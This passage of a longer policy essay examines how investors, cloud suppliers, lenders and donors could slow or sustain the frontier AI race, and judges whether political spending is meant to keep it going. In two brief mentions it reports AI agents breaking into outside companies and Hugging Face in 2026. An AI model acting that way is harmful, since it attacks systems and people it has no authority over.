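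Cloud companies could also make pausing cheaper. Anthropic's commitments for the next year average almost $6 billion a month, so about $17 billion would fall due during a three-month pause if payments were evenly spread. The company could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, but it would lose some of their value. A cloud contract could let a developer postpone part of its payments without penalty while an outside evaluator confirmed that it had stopped training for safety reasons. This would cost the supplier money, but the cost would be small for Google or Amazon, and both would gain more than most if Anthropic avoided a disaster.

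### Seats on the board

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. This made the employees' threat to leave believable, and Altman returned within days. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The episode shows that a large investor and supplier can overpower a board without belonging to it. It also shows that such an investor may side with the chief executive against the board, as Microsoft did when it helped to restore the one the board had removed. Investors with more concern for safety have found it hard to slow a developer down. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause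 training the most powerful models for six months, but Anthropic carried on.

Google and Amazon have no such formal route at Anthropic today, since they hold shares without votes. Their influence depends on their contracts.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have voted on AI proposals for three years. Average support fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The founders of Meta and Alphabet can defeat any proposal because they hold special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have nearly 53 per cent at Alphabet.

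*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the company's votes would have gone without the ten-vote shares, assuming that all their holders followed the board.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
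| Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The founders' control of Alphabet explains why shareholders can't get equal voting rights. But the AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most of the other votes also went against them. None of the proposals asked Alphabet to slow down.

A shareholder proposal can influence a company even if it loses, but suing directors after a preventable accident may achieve more. A lawsuit is the more likely reason Alphabet set up a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal on AI oversight may have contributed. Earlier that year, Alphabet had promised such a committee to settle a case in which shareholders sued its directors, on the company's behalf, over antitrust violations.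 The investors behind the oversight proposal cite a settlement of this kind in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* as evidence that weak governance is expensive.

Shareholder votes count for more at the suppliers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have one vote per share and no founder holds a majority. Yet a proposal at Amazon for a workers' advisory council on AI won 0.001 per cent of the vote. The most successful AI proposal at the three companies, which asked Amazon to report on how data centres affect its climate targets, won 18.4 per cent. The large fund managers could change these results.

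### Selling shares and withholding new money

Selling a developer's shares takes no money away from it, because another investor buys them. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX once owned roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic. Its administrators sold the stake to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment. They were raising cash for creditors, but a sale in protest against AI would also have taken no money from Anthropic, which is now worth well over a trillion dollars.

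Refusing to buy new shares has more effect, provided enough investors do it. On 21 October SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan to postpone Anthropic's listing, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*. The banks went ahead four weeks later, selling about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above their initial range.

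In its latest fundraising, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. It cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and postponed its listing to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion by 2 December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

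This counts against the common reply that if one investor leaves, another will step in. That is true of a single investor in a popular company, but much less true when many investors lose confidence in a company with heavy losses. However, OpenAI's investors seem to have been worried about their returns, and a developer short of cash may release models sooner to win investors back. Cutting off one developer's funding could also just let a rival take its place. A condition that applies to every developer would avoid both problems.

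SOC Investment Group has found a more promising approach, perhaps unintentionally. On 30 November it announced proposals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose what they earn from AI and what they would need to earn to justify their spending. If the answers are disappointing, shareholders may demand less spending for purely financial reasons, which would slow the whole field a little.

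### Lenders and insurers

Lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders. A shareholder in Anthropic might triple their money if a gamble succeeds, while a lender gets only the agreed interest (about 8.5 per cent on Anthropic's riskier debt, according to Zvi) and may lose the loan if lawsuits ruin the company. Lenders routinely attach conditions to loans, and they could make outside safety audits one of them.

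So far, investors and suppliers have been cautious mostly about money. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle was planning for OpenAI, after lenders pushed for stricter terms. The project continued, and Oracle said its development partner had simply chosen another investor.

Insurers have tended to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the developer, its customers or its victims. Insurers would have more influence if they insured developers that passed an inspection, as American insurers did with the owners of steam boilers in the nineteenth century.

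None of these incentives works for the worst outcome, human extinction. Zvi points out that if AI killed everyone, shares and bonds would be equally worthless. A lender or insurer can price the risk of a billion-dollar break-in but has no financial reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction.

### Refusing to supply

Technology companies sometimes turn customers away on moral grounds. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian's sources also said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Microsoft couldn't stop the surveillance by withdrawing its own services.

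Frontier developers would find it hard to replace their suppliers of computing power, because few companies can provide it on the necessary scale. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and AMD design, so every developer would be affected if it made fewer of them. But TSMC would lose a great deal of revenue and probably anger the American government, which wants American companies to have more chips than Chinese companies.

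If Google cut off only Anthropic and cited safety concerns, most people would suspect it of sabotaging a competitor, and antitrust authorities might agree. SpaceX would face the same suspicion. A supplier can avoid this by announcing in advance a standard that applies to all its customers and to itself.

Cloud companies know roughly how many chips each customer is using, so with a developer's consent they could help confirm that it had paused a large training run. This would be less drastic than a threat and may be more useful, particularly if the race is a stag hunt. An independent inspector would have to handle the records, since no developer would want to show them to a rival. Google, Meta and xAI would also need inspectors in their own data centres.

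### Companies built to resist their investors

Anthropic can't easily claim that its shareholders won't let it slow down. Its seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says the trust should have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good as well as profit.

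Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this legal status might lead some investors to value the shares less. Any such effect did not stop the shares from selling above the planned range and rising 17 per cent on the first day. Investors may have decided that safety is good for business, or guessed that the founders will seldom put safety ahead of growth.

The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and Zvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders also have a financial interest in the share price, since each held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which reduces their personal interest but gives them a respectable reason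 to want a high price.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that has controlled OpenAI's business since the 2025 restructuring. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. But at first almost the same people sat on both boards, and the Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company, which was about 26 per cent at the restructuring. The Foundation's legal powers may also fail in practice, since the old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last.

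These structures protect a company from investors who demand speed, but not from competition or the need to pay its bills. Anthropic still has to pay the $895 billion it has committed, however firmly its founders control the votes. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin have equally secure control without a trust, so Meta and Alphabet can't blame their shareholders either. OpenAI can most credibly claim to be under pressure from investors, because it needs new money soon.

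### Fund managers and savers

A fund manager's duty to earn clients a good return can be a reason to slow AI development if those clients have investments across the economy. Fund managers often cite this duty when they say they have no business slowing down a profitable industry. Suppose a pension fund has $5 billion in a developer and $95 billion in other companies. Releasing a model early would raise the value of the fund's stake in the developer by 10 per cent, or $500 million. If the early release also added three percentage points to the chance of an accident that wiped a fifth off the fund's other investments, the expected loss would be $570 million, so the fund would do better if the developer waited.

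Fund managers have little reason to act on such sums. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that an index fund manager pays the full cost of improving a company but collects only a tiny part of the gain in fees. UAO Research (2026) adds that a fund can vote its entire holding at Meta and still lose. Both points are fair, though the second doesn't apply to Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back from environmental campaigns (Insurance Journal, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, 2026), so they are unlikely to lead one on AI.

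In a survey by the pension provider PensionBee, 72 per cent of customers thought shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI, according to FF News. This suggests that investment managers who ignore AI can't assume their clients approve, though the survey covered only one company's customers and the question wasn't about the speed of development.

Small shareholders have no control over the companies they own shares in, and many don't even choose to invest. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares for their savers. Someone with a workplace pension can ask the fund how it votes, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to do much more.

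### The few with real capacity

Among investors and suppliers, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have the most power to change the race, although Alphabet is also a developer. All five supply things that developers can't quickly get elsewhere, and four of them invested in Anthropic in the same month. SoftBank has similar influence over OpenAI for as long as OpenAI struggles to raise money. Pension funds and large fund managers have considerably less power, mainly the ability to outvote the management of Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia if enough of them agreed.

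No single supplier could end the race, and each would lose business by trying. But there are few enough suppliers to negotiate with one another and act as a group, which millions of savers can't do. They would probably need antitrust clearance to set common safety conditions. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each offer their own customers a contract that makes a pause cheaper, without needing anyone else's agreement.

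## Is anyone keeping the race going on purpose?

Some investors in AI companies have also tried to shape the rules of the race. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. The firm is also an investor in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Anthropic has given $40 million to an organization that campaigns for stricter rules. McKeown calls a structural injustice deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit, and she puts sweatshops in this category. Political spending is one of the few places where outsiders can look for evidence that powerful agents are doing this.

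### Four attitudes to a danger

In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, McKeown counts an injustice as deliberate only if powerful agents both profit from it and "actively maintain" it. An agent could take advantage of people without doing anything to keep them vulnerable. Others may know about the danger and accept it, or may not have foreseen it.

| Attitude | What the agent does | Evidence that would show it |
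|---|---|---|
| Not foreseeing | Races without realizing that this endangers other people | No earlier warnings, and a change of course once they arrive |
| Foreseeing and accepting | Knows of the danger and carries on, but would prefer stricter rules for everyone | Its own warnings, and support for a rule that would bind it too |
| Exploiting | Profits from the haste or the lack of rules without acting to preserve them | Income that depends on the race, and no effort for or against a remedy |
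| Maintaining | Acts to stop others from slowing the race, because it benefits | Spending or lobbying against rules that would bind everyone, and records of the reason |

A company's opposition to one bill is weak evidence that it is keeping the race going on purpose, since it may simply think the bill is badly drafted. The evidence is stronger if the company opposes strict and mild bills alike and never names a rule it would accept. Internal messages that show its reasons would be better evidence still. Frontier developers can't claim the first attitude in the table, because their own leaders have often warned of the danger.

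### Wanting to win

A company can intend to win the race without intending the injustice to continue. Winning doesn't require the race to be dangerous, and the company might happily compete under safer conditions if everyone else did. One test is whether its plan would still work if the danger disappeared. A frontier developer's plan would, because its customers don't pay it to put outsiders at risk. On McKeown's account, the clothing companies' plan would fail, because their labour is cheap only while the workers are vulnerable.

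Campaigning against rules is harder to excuse in this way. The distinction Bufacchi borrows between aims and foreseen side effects doesn't excuse an investor who pays to defeat a safety law, because the investor's aim is to prevent the law. Similarly, a bus company that gets speed cameras removed wants its drivers to be free to speed, even though it doesn't want a crash. If the race is unjust because a few companies can endanger people without anyone holding them in check, then the lack of a check is part of the injustice, not a side effect.

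Wanting to win without wanting the race to continue reduces blame somewhat, since someone who only wants to win would accept a rule that applied to everyone. It doesn't remove blame, because racing despite knowing of a grave danger is reckless even if one hopes that nobody gets hurt.

The campaigners have two partial defences. People who sincerely think the danger is small can't intend it to continue, although they may be at fault for believing this against the evidence. McKeown's definition also requires the capacity to remedy the injustice. An investor who can help block a law may lack the power to end the race, but could still stop blocking the law.

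### What lobbying records show

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reports that one of the main subjects was pre-emption, a federal law that would override state AI rules. Congress considered adding pre-emption to the July 2025 tax and spending law but left it out.

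Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 per cent more from July to September than in the same months of 2025. Nvidia declared $2.15 million for the quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology firm.

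Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". American lobbying records don't support this, because companies have to report the subjects they lobbied on and the offices they contacted, but not which side they took. POGO itself notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

In spring 2026 Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's lobbying in the summer included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. That protection would remove one obstacle to cooperating on safety, so this part of OpenAI's lobbying may have been an attempt to make the race less dangerous.

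These disclosures therefore don't show that any company is keeping the race going. Meta's are the most worth investigating because its chief executive has publicly called for faster development. Meta confirmed it was forming a California political committee with tens of millions of dollars for AI-friendly candidates, according to Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC*. One would still need to know which bills Meta tried to stop and what it said about them in private.

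### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is much more open about its aims. It is a network of nonprofits that campaign on issues and super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to oppose efforts that reduce AI's benefits by "unduly constraining or delaying AI development". It also promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority, and the people who support those policies.

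Leading the Future says it wants economic growth, national security and one set of rules for the whole country. In November 2025 its advocacy arm began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). This goal isn't unreasonable, since fifty different laws would be expensive for a start-up and a strong national law would bind every American developer equally. Overriding state laws keeps the race going only if Congress puts little or nothing in their place. The group's spokesman told Reuters that it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", but that phrase is too general to commit it to supporting any actual limit.

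Its largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. The group spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The RAISE Act is mostly about disclosure and would hardly slow developers down, so a group that objected only to heavy restrictions could have chosen a better target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, thinks the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into leaving the industry alone. The crypto industry used the same method in 2024, when it raised a large fund and spent it against candidates who favoured regulation.

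Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had more success by its own measure, since 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. Many of the winners were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

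The donors may still be to blame despite these failures, since on McKeown's view a failed attempt can be blameworthy. Their money may also have had an effect. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that wants no law needs to persuade only a minority. Still, the White House may have done more to stop a safety law by objecting to Utah's bill than Leading the Future did with at least $54 million.

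Andreessen and Horowitz come close to the last attitude in the table. They paid for a campaign against constraints on an industry in which their firm has invested, and the group itself says that one of its purposes is to prevent delay. It is less clear that they intend anyone to remain in danger. In Truthout, Scott links their side's thinking to Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and to a broader movement that sees technological expansion as good for society and regulation as an obstacle. Someone who really believes this thinks the public gains from speed. That belief has been harder to defend since AI agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, but holding it on weak evidence is still different from planning to keep people in danger.

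### Greg Brockman's donation

That defence isn't available to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who with his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's Charter had warned of the danger in 2018, and in autumn 2026 Brockman signed the White House accord and joined Altman in calling for shared limits. He therefore knew of the danger, stood to gain from fast development, and funded a group that had named him as a supporter in its statement opposing delay.

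In 2025 Brockman wrote that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation. It means being thoughtful." He may have expected Leading the Future to support sensible national rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose it, told Reuters that some industry leaders voice insincere support for regulation because they know what the public thinks.

Brockman has since dropped a plan to give another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff the group had become a distraction, which isn't the same as calling it wrong. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to massive pushback from OpenAI employees after the Bores campaign. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives a similar explanation based on internal messages.

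Brockman's first donation is the individual act on record most likely to have been meant to keep the race going, although nobody has published his private reasons for it. His later conduct is evidence against that intent. If he now supports a bill with real limits, the donation will look more like a mistake he corrected.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. A company isn't automatically responsible for how its president spends his fortune, and some of OpenAI's own lobbying was on safety. The better judgment is that OpenAI, as a company, foresees the danger and accepts it.

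Donors' total political giving is a poor guide to what they want for AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than all the AI groups combined. Much of this money supported a party with positions on taxes, immigration and many other subjects, so it can't count as evidence that the donors were trying to keep the AI race going.

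### Money in favour of regulation

Public First, the rival network, reported spending more than $63 million on the midterms, which is above the lowest estimate for Leading the Future. In the Bores campaign, it spent about $15 million to Leading the Future's $8 million. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks put $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending into that contest. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

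Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported in February that the first half would back candidates. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and may not be used to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group can spend more of its other money on candidates when gifts cover its education budget.

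Anthropic says models are improving too fast for transparency alone to be enough. It wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against competitors that train on its models' answers.

Some of this would help Anthropic's business. Strict testing rules cost a small competitor proportionately more, and limits on copying would protect a company that sells access to closed models. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture therefore can't be dismissed just because Anthropic says it is worried about safety. But a government power to block releases would also bind Anthropic, and the government has already made it suspend two models. That Anthropic spent $40 million asking for this power is evidence against the charge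 that it is keeping the race going on purpose, although it remains one of the fastest competitors and so also accepts a danger it foresees.

The people who fund Public First can still have too much influence. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Guardrails Alliance, which also favours regulation, spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two candidates, both of whom lost. Critics object to much the same method in Leading the Future. The philosopher Alice Crary, who wants to keep private money out of politics altogether, points out in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) that having money doesn't reliably mean having good ideas. This applies to both networks, even if one of them is right about regulation.

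### Appeals to competition with China

Both sides appeal to the competition with China, but they draw different conclusions from it. When Leading the Future launched, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, called AI "a race with China" and warned that the wrong policies could cost the United States its economic strength and security, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which represents chipmakers, energy companies, data centres and developers, used the same argument in November 2025. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) reports that the coalition planned to resist increased scrutiny of the industry. Anthropic describes the American lead as tenuous and asks for export controls to protect it.

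The two obvious responses to a fear that China will catch up are to slow China down and to avoid slowing America down. Anthropic recommends the first and also asks for domestic rules, while Leading the Future emphasizes the second. Avoiding a slowdown in America is a weak argument against a disclosure law like the one Bores co-wrote. A group that cites China to oppose even mild rules helps keep the race going, whether or not its fear is sincere.

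The export controls that Anthropic supports may also give China more reason to race. Anthropic can foresee this effect but doesn't need it for any of its plans, so it is a side effect, not a purpose. The same is probably true of many politicians who talk about beating China.

### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026 a much broader group of companies argued against certain restrictions in a letter published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared software now runs most of the internet. Microsoft coordinated the letter, and 25 companies and organizations signed at first, including Nvidia and Meta. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

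The letter's signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safer, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see when they fail. They say that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, whereas open-weight models let many researchers look for flaws and fix them. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and say that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thinks the letter was meant to discourage the government from limiting open models on safety grounds. He considers the worry about such limits reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5.

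Another argument was about national competition. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30 per cent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open models would give other countries the lead in them.

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, but that criminals could misuse powerful ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Scott adds that once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or fix every copy.

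It is hard to tell whether open weights make the race worse. They help followers catch up, which leaves the leader less time for testing. They also make a future limit harder to enforce. But competition from free models reduces what a company earns by being first, and the prospect of those earnings is part of what drives the race. Since the overall effect could be to worsen or ease the race, one can't infer much from it about the signatories' intentions.

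Their interests are easier to identify. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the data centres, so all three gain if AI spreads as widely as possible. Anthropic sells a closed model and gains if competitors can't copy it. The suppliers are exploiting the race in the sense used here, because they profit from it whoever wins. They opposed one kind of restriction by signing the letter, but a government could accept their whole case for open models and still require developers to test models before release. The letter alone doesn't show that Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon wants to keep the frontier race going.

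### Does talk of an unavoidable race serve the companies?

Scott thinks the Open Weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* have more in common than they seem to. Both assume that AI development will continue and that private companies will own the results. He argues that talk of a race with China makes restraint look like surrender, so the public can discuss how to manage AI but not whether to refuse it. Governments then consult the companies that create the danger as experts on it, and those companies help write their own rules.

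Crary makes a similar complaint about longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a top moral priority. She argues that it lets AI companies present the race to build AGI as a kind of philanthropy, which makes data workers and polluted neighbourhoods seem unimportant by comparison. She notes that Musk has said his businesses "are philanthropy", and that technology billionaires have funded several institutes that study catastrophic risk.

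The funding is a good reason to read this research critically, but it doesn't show that anyone produced the research to keep the race going. Crary mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early influence on these ideas, who wants governments to stop AI research by force if necessary. Ideas that lead some of their best-known supporters to demand a shutdown are unreliable cover for companies that want to carry on. Crary also doubts that language models will become agents in the full sense, able to reflect on their reasons, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face three months after her talk didn't need that ability to be dangerous.

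The companies' best reply is that those who describe the race as a trap, including Anthropic and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, often ask for regulation. Scott accepts that many signatories may be sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary, but he objects that their statement doesn't explain who would decide when to slow down, or on what evidence. That is a fair criticism of a vague request, but it applies much less to Anthropic's request, which includes penalties and independent tests.

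In their statement, the employees claim that no company can stop the race alone. That is a reason to pass a law, so it is unfair to accuse them of prolonging the race by saying it. Claiming that nobody can stop the race is a reason not to try. An executive who claims this while paying to defeat the people who write safety laws has a much weaker defence against that accusation.

Scott's criticism could be right without anyone having acted on purpose. A belief can suit the companies, attract investors and discourage regulators even if everyone who spreads it is sincere. Scott acknowledges this, writing that the connection between the two letters "requires no secret agreement". So he is describing the kind of self-sustaining structure Young had in mind, not a deliberate injustice in McKeown's sense.

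If a bill with real limits on the speed of AI development reaches a vote in Congress in 2027, whether each company supports it, opposes it or stays silent may be better evidence of its intentions. A company that says competition forces it to race will find it hard to explain why it opposed a law that would also slow its rivals.
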